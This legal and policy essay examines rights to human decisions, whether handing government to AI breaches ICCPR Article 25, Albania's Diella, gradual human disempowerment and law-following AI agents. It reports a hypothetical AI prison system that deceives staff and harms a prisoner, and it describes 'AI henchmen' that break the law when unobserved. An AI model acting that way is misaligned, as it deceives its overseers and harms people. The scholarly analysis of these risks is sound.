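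In France, the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court and the government's legal adviser, recommended in a 2014 study that human intervention be "real and not merely formal". A member of parliament later asked the government what it intended to do about this, in a question published on the Assemblée nationale's website. The 2018 ruling restricts algorithms that are the *sole* basis of a decision, so an authority could still use a self-revising model by adding a token human signature.

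Italian law has the best wording against token signatures, because an official who has not examined a result has neither validated nor refuted it. The judgment on decision support weakens this protection if courts accept the authority's description of its system. A claimant can rely on the word "strictly" to argue that an official who follows the software in 995 of 1,000 cases has not kept the decision for herself.

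In all three countries, claimants can fall back on Article 22 of the GDPR when a decision concerns an individual and has serious effects. A routine signature does not satisfy Article 22, so an authority whose officials merely sign automated decisions needs a statute authorising the automation, even if national law treats the officials as the decision-makers. A company refused a permit by software in the same way cannot use Article 22, which protects only individuals.

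## Applying the right to take part in public affairs

A legislature can repeal most of the national rules that reserve decisions for officials, and few of those rules cover lawmaking or budgeting. Article 25 of the ICCPR binds more than 170 states and concerns government as a whole.

Article 25 promises every citizen "the right and the opportunity" to share in government, without discrimination or "unreasonable restrictions". Paragraph (a) covers "the conduct of public affairs", in which citizens may take part in person or through "freely chosen representatives". Paragraph (b) covers voting and standing in genuine periodic elections with universal and equal suffrage and a secret ballot, and paragraph (c) covers access to public service on general terms of equality.

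The UN Human Rights Committee, eighteen independent experts who monitor the treaty, explained these words in *General Comment 25 (57)* (1996). The comment calls the conduct of public affairs "a broad concept" that relates to political power, in particular legislative, executive and administrative power. The concept includes all of public administration and the making and carrying out of policy, from local councils to international bodies. A national budget, a town plan and the running of a benefits office are therefore all public affairs. The AI Act's entry on democracy is narrower and covers only elections and referendums.

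In paragraph 7 of the comment, the Committee infers from Article 25 that the representatives citizens choose must "in fact exercise governmental power" and answer for it at elections. General comments do not bind states, but the International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give great weight to the Committee's interpretation of the treaty.

### The argument against handing government to AI

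Suppose a state keeps its parliament and its elections but lets an AI system write every bill, budget and regulation. Members of parliament approve the texts in a single vote each month, and ministers sign whatever the system sends them. The argument that this state breaches Article 25 runs as follows:

1. Making laws, carrying them out and administering them are the conduct of public affairs.
2. Every citizen has a right to take part in that conduct, directly or through freely chosen representatives.
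3. Representatives must in fact exercise governmental power and answer for it at elections.
4. In this state, the AI system exercises the power, and the representatives only give its choices legal form.
5. The system is not itself a freely chosen representative, and the citizens are not governing directly.
6. The state therefore denies every citizen the right in paragraph (a).

Steps 1 and 2 come almost word for word from the treaty and the comment. Step 3 relies on paragraph 7, which most obviously fits a country where an army or a monarch governs behind an elected parliament. The breach there is that the representatives lack power, so it should not matter whether a general, a foreign company or a program holds it instead. The argument therefore doesn't need a rule against machines, and Article 25 does not contain one.

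Step 5 is less secure than it looks, because voters might one day elect a program. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the idea to a 2017 petition to enter Alisa, a virtual assistant from the Russian company Yandex, in the 2018 presidential election. A human candidate who promises to vote as a model advises would still be a representative, since he can break the promise and voters can remove him. Voters could also remove an elected program, and a state might argue that this is all the accountability paragraph 7 demands. The better reply is that Article 25(b) gives the right to be elected to citizens. The comment treats sitting in a legislature or holding executive office as one way they take part directly, and no citizen could do so in a seat filled by a program.

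### How much a government may delegate

Most of the dispute is about step 4. Article 25 mentions no human decision-makers other than citizens and their representatives, and it has no equivalent of the GDPR's right to human intervention. Software that sends out fee notices under a tariff set by parliament does not violate it. Paragraph (c) adds little, because it guarantees equal access only to posts that exist. A government that replaced 10,000 clerks with software would not deny anyone equal access to the remaining jobs.

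Democracies also let unelected officials make important decisions. Governors of independent central banks set interest rates, and voters cannot dismiss them. This is generally thought compatible with democracy because parliament defines the bank's task and can amend the law. If parliament gave an AI system the same task under the same statute, it would be hard to challenge the arrangement under Article 25. Governors can explain their decisions to a parliamentary committee, but a model can produce explanations too, and legislators already struggle to check those of economists.

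The scope of the delegation is a better ground for distinguishing the two cases. A central bank holds one power, and the elected government holds the others, including the power to take that one back. In the imagined state, everything is delegated to the system, which even drafts the laws on what to delegate, so nobody is left to supervise it on the voters' behalf.

States also have wide freedom in designing their institutions. The UN Human Rights Committee leaves the allocation of powers to "the constitution and other laws" and does not prescribe an electoral system. It had taken a similar approach in *Marshall v. Canada* (1991), a complaint by leaders of the Mikmaq, an indigenous people in eastern Canada. In the 1980s Canada held constitutional conferences on aboriginal self-government and invited four national associations to represent about 600 groups. The Mikmaq asked unsuccessfully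 for their own seat. They had not chosen the association that was supposed to represent them, and it did not pass on their proposals.

The Committee agreed that the conferences were the conduct of public affairs, but found no violation. Each state's legal system determines whether citizens take part directly or through representatives. Even a group directly affected by a decision has no unconditional right to choose how it takes part. Consultation may be good practice, but Article 25(a) does not guarantee it.

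This weakens any claim that citizens must have a say before a ministry adopts a model. A tenants' union could not rely on Article 25 to demand a seat on the committee that buys the housing ministry's software. But the Committee's reason for refusing the Mikmaq helps the argument against AI government. It considered it "beyond dispute" that public affairs in a democracy are the task of elected representatives and lawfully appointed officials. Canada had similarly argued that the right is satisfied when chosen representatives make the decisions entrusted to them. A state that relies on *Marshall* to exclude citizens from a decision therefore has to show that its representatives took part in it. However, the Committee was deciding who should attend a conference and had no reason to consider whether anything other than a person could govern.

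The table applies the comment's words "in fact" to five arrangements. The Committee has not ruled on any of them.

| Arrangement | Likely result under Article 25(a) |
|---|---|
| Software sends fee notices under a tariff set by parliament | No breach |
| An AI system sets interest rates, and parliament can change its mandate or end it | Probably no breach |
| Ministers commission drafts from an AI system and rewrite or reject some of them | No breach |
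| Parliament passes AI-written laws unread, and no ministry still has staff who could write one | Arguable breach |
| An AI system issues laws that parliament cannot repeal | Breach |

The case in the fourth row would be hard to prove. If parliament amends only 4 of 300 AI-written bills, its members may have stopped governing, or they may simply agree with the bills. Members of governing parties have long passed their ministers' bills without reading them closely, but a minister who answers to parliament has decided what those bills should do. A complainant would do better to ask whether any elected person decided the content of the AI-written bills, and whether the government could still do the work without the system.

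### Who can complain and what a finding achieves

A citizen can take a complaint to the Human Rights Committee only if the state has joined the First Optional Protocol, a separate treaty. Germany, France, Italy and Albania have joined it, but the United Kingdom and the United States have not. The complainant must first try the remedies available in that state. Companies cannot complain, and foreign residents cannot rely on Article 25 because it protects only citizens.

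The complainant must also be a victim personally, because the Committee does not review laws or practices in the abstract. This requirement is harder to meet when a government gives up its power, since everyone loses the same thing, but it does not rule out a complaint. In 2002 the Committee found in favour of a resident of Rožňava in Slovakia, where the number of residents per councillor differed widely between districts without good reason. He could point to the figures for his own district, but a citizen whose parliament has slowly stopped deciding anything has no such figures to point to.

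Groups face further obstacles. Peoples have a right to self-determination under Article 1 of the ICCPR, but they cannot bring a claim about it under the Optional Protocol, as the UN Human Rights Committee confirmed in *Marshall*. An earlier Mikmaq complaint from 1980 failed because its author had not proved that he could act for his people, according to the University of Saskatchewan's *Documentary History of A.D. v. Canada, Communication No. 78/1980*.

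If the Committee finds a violation, it publishes its "views" and normally asks the state to report on its response within 180 days. Views do not have the force of a court judgment, but the state has promised in Article 2 of the ICCPR to give victims an effective remedy, and by joining the protocol it accepted that the Committee may decide whether there was a violation. The Committee could ask a government to return decisions to parliament and prevent similar violations. It could not annul a law or fine anyone, and states often fail to comply. In countries that have not joined the protocol, the Committee can still raise the matter when it examines the reports that all ICCPR parties must submit.

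Europeans have a stronger forum for part of the problem in the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments bind the state concerned. Article 3 of the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees free elections to the legislature. In 1999 the Court held that the United Kingdom had wrongly excluded a resident of Gibraltar from elections to the European Parliament, after examining how much influence that parliament had on legislation. A voter could ask the Court to examine a parliament's influence in the same way if it approved a model's drafts without scrutiny. The guarantee does not extend to ministries, where most of the software is likely to be used.

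### Whether citizens can give the power away

Suppose 62% of voters in a referendum chose to abolish elections and let an AI system govern permanently. Supporters could cite the UN Human Rights Committee, which counts choosing or changing a constitution as a way of taking part directly in public affairs. The Committee also recognises that peoples have the right to choose their form of government.

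But Article 25 gives the right to every citizen, including the 38% who voted no and the children who will come of age later. Elections must be periodic so that the government's authority "continues to be based on" the will of the voters, and a single vote cannot establish that will permanently. The comment also applies "whatever form of constitution" is in force, and it rules out reading Article 25 as permission to destroy the treaty's rights. A majority that ends elections therefore puts its state in breach, even if the national constitution allows the change.

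The state could not avoid Article 25 by leaving the treaty. North Korea tried to withdraw in 1997, and the Committee concluded that year that the ICCPR does not permit withdrawal. A state can suspend Article 25 in a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, but only as far and for as long as the emergency strictly requires. That might make a temporary AI administration lawful after a catastrophe, but not a permanent one.

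Voters have more room to delegate decisions to a model if the delegation can be reversed. A referendum that let a model allocate the transport budget for five years, with parliament free to end the arrangement at any time, would probably be compatible with Article 25, because the voters would be using their power to decide how to administer one part of public affairs. But parliament could keep the legal power to end the arrangement and still find it hard to use once the officials who knew how to do the work have gone.

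An individual can decline to use the right, since the ICCPR does not oblige anyone to vote, but she may not be able to bind herself not to use it. The UN Human Rights Committee states that citizens cannot waive the secrecy of the ballot or their protection from coercion over how they vote. It does not say this of every right in Article 25, but its position on these two suggests how it would treat a contract to give up such rights. An app might, for example, offer €50 to users who promise to vote as it recommends and to send a photograph of the ballot paper. Asking the app for advice is harmless, but the promise and the photograph would give up the protections that the Committee says citizens cannot waive.

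An individual has even less power to waive the requirement that representatives really govern. The GDPR lets a loan applicant agree to a solely automated decision because the decision is about her. If she told her government that she did not mind whether parliament decided anything, the state would still owe everyone else a working parliament.

### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

A newer treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, deals directly with AI and democracy. The Council, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025.

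Under Article 5, states must have measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI systems to undermine the integrity, independence and effectiveness of democratic institutions. They must also seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. The word "effectiveness" may support the argument above, because a parliament that decides nothing is not effective. But "seek to ensure" obliges states only to try. A government could also argue that an AI system does not undermine a parliament that adopted it willingly.

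The convention applies to public authorities and to companies acting for them. States choose how to address the risks from other companies, and need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. The convention creates no court and no procedure for individual complaints. The parties meet to review how it is working, and each must have an independent national body to oversee compliance.

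The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It binds only those that have ratified it, and a signature alone creates little more than a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose. Anyone who wants to rely on it against a particular state can check the Council's online treaty list for that state's ratification and any declarations made with it.

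### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a member of his government and promised that it would make public tenders "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on the state's online services portal, where it had helped with about a million enquiries and documents, according to Fortune (2025).

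Diella never legally became a minister. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the president's cabinet list did not include it, and that the president made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". When Diella addressed parliament on 18 September, it used Rama's speaking time. The government's programme passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat parliament, while the opposition boycotted the vote.

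Lawyers objected that a minister must be a physical person who can answer to citizens. Thirty-nine members of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the passages on the virtual minister in presidential decrees of 12 and 15 September 2025. According to the Court's announcement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), they argued that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. They said this encroached on the powers of other institutions and bypassed the guarantees for appointing ministers.

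On 8 October 2026 the Court rejected the request by a majority. It declared that the use of AI cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, or change who is responsible for them. It then found that it could not review the decrees on any of the available grounds. The passages affected only the prime minister and laid down no general rule. The members of parliament were not a party to any conflict between institutions. Diella did not hold office, so there was no office-holder whose eligibility could be challenged.

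The Court's full reasons followed on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the Court's description of Diella as a program without legal capacity, to which the rules on choosing ministers do not apply. The Court regarded it as a tool for processing data in public procurement. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the passages as unconstitutional.

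Later challengers can quote the Court against any official who claims that Diella has made a decision. But the Court had nothing to review because the program had no legal status, and a program can gain influence without one. Article 25 of the ICCPR concerns who exercises power in fact, so a citizen could raise the program's influence under it even though the decrees made no formal legal change.

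On the facts so far, she would lose, because Rama holds the power and answers to an elected parliament, and nobody has shown that Diella decides anything. An IT specialist told DW in 2025 that Diella was "just a chatbot". In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* noted that the government had still not fully explained how it would oversee tenders.

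The government's plans go further. In November 2026 Rama told a forum in Paris that the aim was to run public procurement entirely with AI, according to 24 Orë's *Inteligjenca Artificiale do të jetë ndryshim loje* (2026). A week later he launched a new model of centralised purchasing. Abc News' *Revolucion digjital në prokurimet publike, Rama* (2026) reports his announcement that everything now goes through Diella, while *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* (2026) describes it as helping businesses. These roles are very different, because a system that helps a firm fill in its forms has no public power, while one that ranks the bids may have a great deal.

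Suppose Diella comes to rank the bids in 5,000 tenders a year, and officials accept 4,990 of its rankings. Awarding public contracts is part of public administration, so it falls within Article 25. An Article 25 complaint would probably still fail as long as ministers set the criteria, could correct the results and had to defend them in parliament. Procurement, like setting interest rates, is only one public power among many. A losing bidder would do better to challenge the award in an administrative court and cite the Constitutional Court's statement that AI cannot replace public powers.

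Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews reports that nobody had been indicted by August 2026 and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case still shows why "incorruptible" is the wrong word for software. Whoever can alter the model or its data can influence contract awards, and voters did not choose those people. The French commission of 1975 had the same worry about specialists who build models for officials.

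In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026. An adviser without a vote would be unlikely to breach Article 25 of the ICCPR, even in a country bound by it. The UAE has not joined the ICCPR, so its citizens could not invoke the article even if the system were given a vote.

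## Working out whether individual rights add up to collective human control

A government can appoint a non-voting AI adviser to its cabinet without breaking any treaty, and a bank may also be acting legally if it replaces its loan officers with AI after its customers agree. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their societies through many such steps, without any AI system seizing power.

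Kulveit and colleagues argue that people steer the economy, culture and the state explicitly when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and implicitly because institutions cannot function without their work. A government needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army, so it has reason to educate them and cannot ignore them for long. Officials can also refuse orders. The implicit influence is easy to overlook because no society has yet existed without it. They compare a future government that lives on taxes from AI profits with today's oil states, which depend less on their citizens and can be less responsive to them.

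People could lose collective control without any AI system planning it. A firm that keeps people in charge may lose business to a faster competitor, and a state that relies on human officials may fall behind its rivals. People stop training for work they expect software to take over, so fewer people can do it. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. Kulveit and colleagues believe that the loss could become irreversible and might even lead to human extinction.

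This argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons, and nobody has yet measured the process. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for it, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that the scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. That assumption matters a great deal for extinction but less for rights against automated decisions, because software that can take over much of a caseworker's job already exists.

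### Five lawful steps in a town hall

Suppose a town council in the EU pays housing grants and takes the following steps over ten years.

| What the council does | Why the law allows it |
|---|---|
| A model recommends an answer to each application, and caseworkers weigh it | A person still decides |
| Software decides the simple cases alone | A statute authorises this and guarantees human intervention |
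| The council leaves posts empty when caseworkers retire | It still has a competent overseer and enough staff for complaints |
| The model drafts new criteria for grants, and councillors adopt them | The criteria are not a decision about any one person |
| The council stops training new caseworkers | Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act obliges it to preserve the skill |

No applicant has lost a legal right at any point, and at the end the councillors may still lawfully return to human decisions whenever they like. But few people at the town hall have ever decided an application without software. If the councillors dislike the criteria, they will have to ask the model to draft others and estimate what those would cost.

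### What individual rights keep in place

A strict right to a human decision would have stopped this process at the second step, because the council would have needed caseworkers for every application. Such a right can require many more staff than a right to ask for a review. In a hypothetical country, organisations make 10 million significant decisions about people each year. If a person spends six minutes on each one, the work takes a million hours, or 625 full-time jobs of 1,600 hours a year. If software decides first and one person in a hundred asks for a half-hour review, it takes 50,000 hours, or about 31 jobs.

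The 625 reviewers can train their successors, notice when a rule produces absurd results, and refuse to take part in something wrong. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, make a similar point about coups. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues consider this reliance on a diverse and imperfectly loyal workforce a significant safeguard against tyranny.

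However, people can keep their jobs and still lose their skills. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with better software put in less effort, and someone who has spent ten years confirming good recommendations may no longer be able to manage without them. The Dutch regulator's suggestion that reviewers decide some cases before seeing the software's answer would also help them maintain their skills.

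A prohibition also changes whole systems. A bank that breaches Article 22 cannot comply by assigning an officer only to the applicant who complained. It has to find an exception or reorganise its lending, and the Uber fine gave other platforms a reason to comply before anyone sues them. Court rulings also affect organisations beyond the parties, as when OQ's dispute with SCHUFA settled the law for similar credit agencies across the EU.

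### What individual rights leave out

People can be judged by other people and still have no say over the standards, as with the lenders who all apply one model's criteria. Suppose a ministry adopts a model's proposal to demand more evidence of hardship, and 40,000 more households lose their benefits. A conscientious reviewer will catch cases in which the software misapplied the new standard, but she has to confirm the other decisions because they are correct under the rule.

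Article 22 also does not cover general policy, news feeds or most decisions about groups, which account for much of the influence over a society. And it concerns only a small part of what makes governments depend on people. A right to have an official read one's file does not make a government need its citizens' taxes once AI companies supply most of its revenue, or need their military service once it relies on autonomous weapons.

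Competition puts pressure on these rights. Kulveit and colleagues support laws that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect them to serve mostly as "stopgaps". The more value such a law sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to evade it, and countries that keep the law may fall behind those that do not. Recent legislation gives this prediction mixed support. The United Kingdom gave up the general prohibition in 2026, and the European Commission proposed to loosen it. But the Council's June draft restored it, and the Platform Work Directive introduced a stricter rule for drivers and couriers.

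Individual rights can preserve some of what collective control needs, chiefly trained people in positions where they can object. They do this best when the law requires a person to be involved before the decision is made, and poorly when it provides one only on request. They cannot supply collective control, because no applicant has a right to set the criteria. Even their partial contribution depends on people keeping their rights.

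### A million waivers

In an example with invented figures, a country has one million inhabitants, each with a right to a human decision, and a company offers 5 euros to anyone who waives it. Each waiver reduces the demand for human reviewers, and so reduces the skill and independent scrutiny that benefit the whole population. This loss costs every inhabitant 0.00002 euros, including the person who waived the right.

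Someone who waives gains 5 euros and loses 0.00002 euros through her own choice, so she comes out 4.99998 euros ahead however many others waive. This makes waiving what economists call a dominant strategy. But if all one million people waive, each gains 5 euros and loses 20 from the combined waivers, ending up 15 euros worse off than if nobody had waived.

More generally, let *g* be the gain to a person from waiving, *c* the cost of one waiver to each person and *n* the number of people. A person gains by waiving if *g* is greater than *c*, but everyone is worse off if all waive and *n* × *c* is greater than *g*. Both conditions hold when *g* lies between *c* and *n* × *c*, a range that is very wide in a large population. In this example it runs from 0.00002 to 20 euros.

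The damage also starts long before everyone has waived the right. Once 250,000 people have waived it, the accumulated cost is 5 euros per person, which cancels out what those people earned by waiving it. The 750,000 who kept the right are each 5 euros worse off.

The result depends heavily on the cost of each waiver.

| Cost of one waiver to each person | Each person's loss if all waive | Each person's net result |
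|---|---|---|
| 0.000002 euros | 2 euros | 3 euros better off |
| 0.000005 euros | 5 euros | No change |
| 0.00002 euros | 20 euros | 15 euros worse off |
| 0.0001 euros | 100 euros | 95 euros worse off |

Each person gains by waiving in all four rows, so people's acceptance of such offers does not show whether the outcome is good or bad for them. At a cost of 0.000002 euros, the company's offer makes everyone richer, and a law against it would cost each inhabitant 3 euros.

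Whether one person's waiver harms the others is contested, and it may even help them. Suppose ten loan officers each read 1,000 applications a year, and half the applicants waive. If the bank keeps all ten officers, each has 500 files and can spend twice as long on every one. If it keeps five, the remaining applicants get as much time as before. If it keeps four, each officer has 1,250 files, and the applicants who did not waive get a hastier reading. The waivers harm the others in this example only if the bank cuts its staff by a larger share than the work falls. The wider harm, to a society's ability to run its own institutions, is harder to estimate, and nobody has a figure for it.

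The harm may also come all at once. Suppose waivers do no damage until 900,000 people have waived, because the remaining 100,000 provide enough work to keep reviewers employed. One more waiver then ends human review for everybody, costing each person 20 euros. Someone who knew her waiver would be the decisive one would refuse, since she would lose 20 euros to gain 5. But if she does not know how many others have waived, she should refuse only if she sees more than a one in four chance that hers is decisive. Here a cap of 900,000 waivers would work better than a ban, because it would prevent the collapse and still let most people take the money.

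### Lessons from privacy

Writers on privacy have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In *Legislating Privacy* (1995), the political scientist Priscilla Regan argued that privacy has value for society as well as for individuals. One of her reasons was that technology and markets make it hard for any one person to have privacy unless everyone has a similar minimum.

In *Privacy as a Public Good* (2015), the law professors Joshua Fairfield and Christoph Engel use economics to argue that someone who is careless with her data also exposes facts about other people without their consent. If people consider only how their choices affect themselves, a society will protect privacy too little, even if all its members care about it equally. In credit scoring, for example, SCHUFA rated OQ by the behaviour of people who resembled her, so other people's records affected her loan.

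Harm to others is easier to show for privacy than for human review, because one can often name the fact about a person that somebody else's data revealed. The loss of a human reviewer leaves no such evidence. In both cases, though, a person consents on her own behalf to something whose harm falls partly on others.

Fairfield and Engel did not conclude that only a ban could help. In experiments, people contribute to shared goods more often than simple economic models predict, especially when they can talk to each other or penalise those who contribute nothing. Unionised couriers could agree to refuse waivers together, but this would be much harder for a million strangers who each see the company's offer on their own phone.

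### Rights that nobody can give away

One legal remedy is to make the right impossible to give away. The classic analysis, *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972), distinguishes three ways the law can protect an entitlement. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a person's house must pay a price the owner accepts. Under a liability rule, someone can take the house without the owner's agreement by paying a price set by a public body, as when the state needs the land for a road. If an entitlement is inalienable, the law forbids its transfer even when buyer and seller both want it.

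All three rules could apply to the right to a human decision. The company in the example relies on a property rule when it buys waivers at 5 euros each. A regulator could instead charge 20 euros for each waiver, the total cost that one waiver imposes on the million inhabitants. Only people who gain more than 20 euros would then waive. Someone who values an instant answer at 50 euros could still get one, but the regulator would have to know that the right charge is 20 euros and not 2 or 200. Making the right inalienable requires less precise knowledge, because the legislature needs only to be confident that the total cost of a waiver usually exceeds the gain.

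Calabresi and Melamed argued that some entitlements should be inalienable because selling them harms outsiders. If a landowner sells to a polluter, the neighbours suffer. In theory they could pay him not to sell, but there are many of them and each hopes that the others will pay. Forbidding the sale may then be the efficient solution. The million inhabitants have the same difficulty, since no one will pay a stranger 5 euros to keep her right when the payer gains only 0.00002 euros from it.

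In *Market-Inalienability*, the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin (1987) opposed the view that people should be able to trade anything that has a willing buyer and seller. She distinguished fungible property, which money can replace without loss, from things so bound up with who a person is that replacing them with money harms her. She called things market-inalienable if people may give them away but not sell them.

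Making the right to a human decision market-inalienable, in Radin's sense, would protect people from commercial pressure better than from convenience. An applicant could still choose software freely, but no company could pay her to do so or charge her more if she refused. In the example, nobody would waive the right, because the 5 euros would disappear. But if the 5 euros stands for time she saves by getting an answer at once, a ban on payment changes nothing and the million waivers still happen.

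Radin's later essay, *From Babyselling to Boilerplate*, discusses the argument that some sales are wrong because they are "desperate exchanges", in which a person agrees only because she badly needs what she gets in return. A tenant who needs a flat by Friday might accept automated screening for this reason. If the landlord puts the waiver in a standard contract, she may not even notice it. The GDPR addresses both problems by requiring that consent be free and separate from other terms, but it does not address the well-informed customer who is under no pressure and waives the right because it suits her.

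### The objection from paternalism

A rule against waivers overrides an adult's judgment about her own affairs. She may know how often loan officers and software make mistakes, prefer the software and need the 5-euro discount. It seems condescending to make her keep a protection she does not want, and the rule most hurts people to whom a small discount matters.

Some defenders of inalienability accept part of the charge of paternalism. Calabresi and Melamed observed that a society may regard certain goods as essential "regardless of individual desires". If the rule rested only on that view, it would be paternalistic, and its supporters would have to explain why a loan decision should count as essential, as education does.

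The waiver example supports a different reply, because each person in it is right that waiving benefits her. A ban protects her from the other 999,999 waivers rather than from her own, just as a fishing quota protects one boat's catch by limiting everyone else's. Compared with universal waiving, the ban would leave every inhabitant 15 euros better off, so each would have a reason to vote for it. Calabresi and Melamed also discussed people who bind themselves in advance, like Ulysses, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could listen to the Sirens safely. Voters who forbid their own future waivers bind themselves in a similar way.

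This reply is only as strong as the premise that waivers harm others. If the cost were 0.000002 euros, the same vote would go against the ban. Anyone who uses the argument should give the customer some evidence of how her waiver affects other people. So far, supporters of non-waivable rights have mostly offered plausible reasoning instead.

Fennell (2009) gives another reason that does not rest on customers' weaknesses. *Adjusting Alienability* examines how limits on the transfer of ordinary goods change the decisions people make earlier. A lender that knows it cannot obtain waivers has less reason to build a service without staff, or to raise its standard price so that it can offer a "discount" for waiving. The customer is then less likely to face the unattractive choice that made her consent look sensible.

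A legislature can restrict waiver of these rights without banning it entirely. In *Limited Inalienability Rules*, Porat and Sugarman (2019) examine partial restrictions and how they moderate the effects of a full ban, and consider paternalism, distributive justice and personhood as grounds for making rights inalienable. The GDPR already restricts waiver in part, since an applicant can give up human involvement before the decision but not the right to ask for it afterwards. Lawmakers could go further by forbidding waivers for decisions that threaten a person's home or livelihood, or by capping the share of decisions that an organisation may automate by consent. A cap would protect the shared benefit directly by keeping a minimum number of reviewers at work, however many customers preferred software.

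None of these rules binds the legislature. Parliament can repeal a right that the law forbids individuals to sell, and in many countries a simple majority is enough.

### What changes if AI agents obey the law

O'Keefe and colleagues propose building a safeguard into AI agents, systems that can carry out tasks on a computer. They focus on future agents as capable as human experts, and want developers to design them to be loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. They call the alternative "AI henchmen", agents that obey the law only when breaking it might get the people they work for into trouble.

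The proposal would make the AI agent itself a "legal actor", an entity with legal duties but not necessarily any rights. The companies and officials behind it would keep their own responsibilities and would also have to ensure that it follows the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical evaluation, notes that O'Keefe and colleagues build on the long-standing law of agency, which assumes that a human agent must obey the law whatever the principal wants.

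Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, point out that AI systems do not have legal duties under existing law. They suggest that developers could still design a system to follow the rules that would apply to a human in its place, and they regard this as a minimum standard for safe behaviour.

Some scholars doubt that software should have duties. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports concerns that giving software duties could draw attention away from developers, and that a fair hearing about an agent's conduct might require giving the agent some rights, such as a right to counsel. Workshop participants found the case for law-following agents stronger in government than in business, because officials and states are often immune from lawsuits.

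A law-following AI agent could refuse an illegal order, or an illegal way of carrying out a lawful one. In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' examples, an AI system running a prison deceives the staff in order to withhold a prisoner's medicine, and his eyesight is permanently damaged. A law-following agent would not do this. In a benefits office, such an agent could refuse to falsely record that an official had read 1,000 files. It would refuse every time, whereas a human clerk might give in to a manager.

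An AI agent that follows only the laws that would bind a person in its place could still deny people their right to a human decision. Suppose a bank instructs such an agent to decide 10,000 loan applications, and no exception in Article 22 applies. A human employee could lawfully decide them, so the agent would go ahead, although Article 22 forbids these decisions because software makes them. It would refuse only if its designers had also included the laws that apply specifically to automated decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open which laws an agent should follow, but consider central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law much more important than niche areas. If designers included Article 22, the agent could prevent all 10,000 breaches before any applicant had to complain.

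But if the bank has valid consent from all 10,000 applicants, the agent has no legal ground to refuse. In the town hall, too, every request the council makes is lawful, whether for a recommendation, a decision in a simple case or a draft of new criteria, so an agent that obeys the law perfectly would help the council through all five steps.

Human caseworkers could have warned the councillors that nobody would be left to do the work, spoken to a newspaper or resigned, even though the plan was legal. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral actions are legal, often rightly so, and they prefer to constrain AI agents by law rather than moral values because voters have some control over the law. That is a good reason not to let software companies decide which lawful policies a government may carry out. But law-following agents provide only part of the resistance that is lost when they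 replace officials. Kulveit and colleagues expect some governments to prefer AI systems because such systems do not challenge authority out of personal conviction.

Some handovers would give the agent grounds to refuse because the order itself would be illegal, such as a government's order to cancel an election or falsify the results. But if parliament approves 300 AI-written bills a year without reading them, any breach of Article 25 of the ICCPR arises from the pattern, so an agent asked to draft one of those bills has not received an illegal order.

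The agent's constraints also change whenever the law does. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote that machines working properly are "not merely law abiding; they are embodiments of law". If parliament repealed the right to a human decision, a workforce of such agents could stop applying it the next day, whereas human officials might object or delay. O'Keefe and colleagues worry about a related concentration of power, in which a single judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent at once. They suggest that randomly chosen panels of judges hear such disputes.

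They also consider whether governments should avoid AI agents or use far fewer. They take no firm position but are sceptical of the idea, partly because agents could improve public services and help regulators supervise other AI systems, and partly because rival states might adopt them anyway, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A more modest rule could require each public body to employ enough trained people to take over its essential decisions, and to let them practise regularly without software. The duty would fall on the public body whatever applicants chose, so their waivers could not remove it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue to subsidise human participation in key sectors, which could help pay for these staff and their training.
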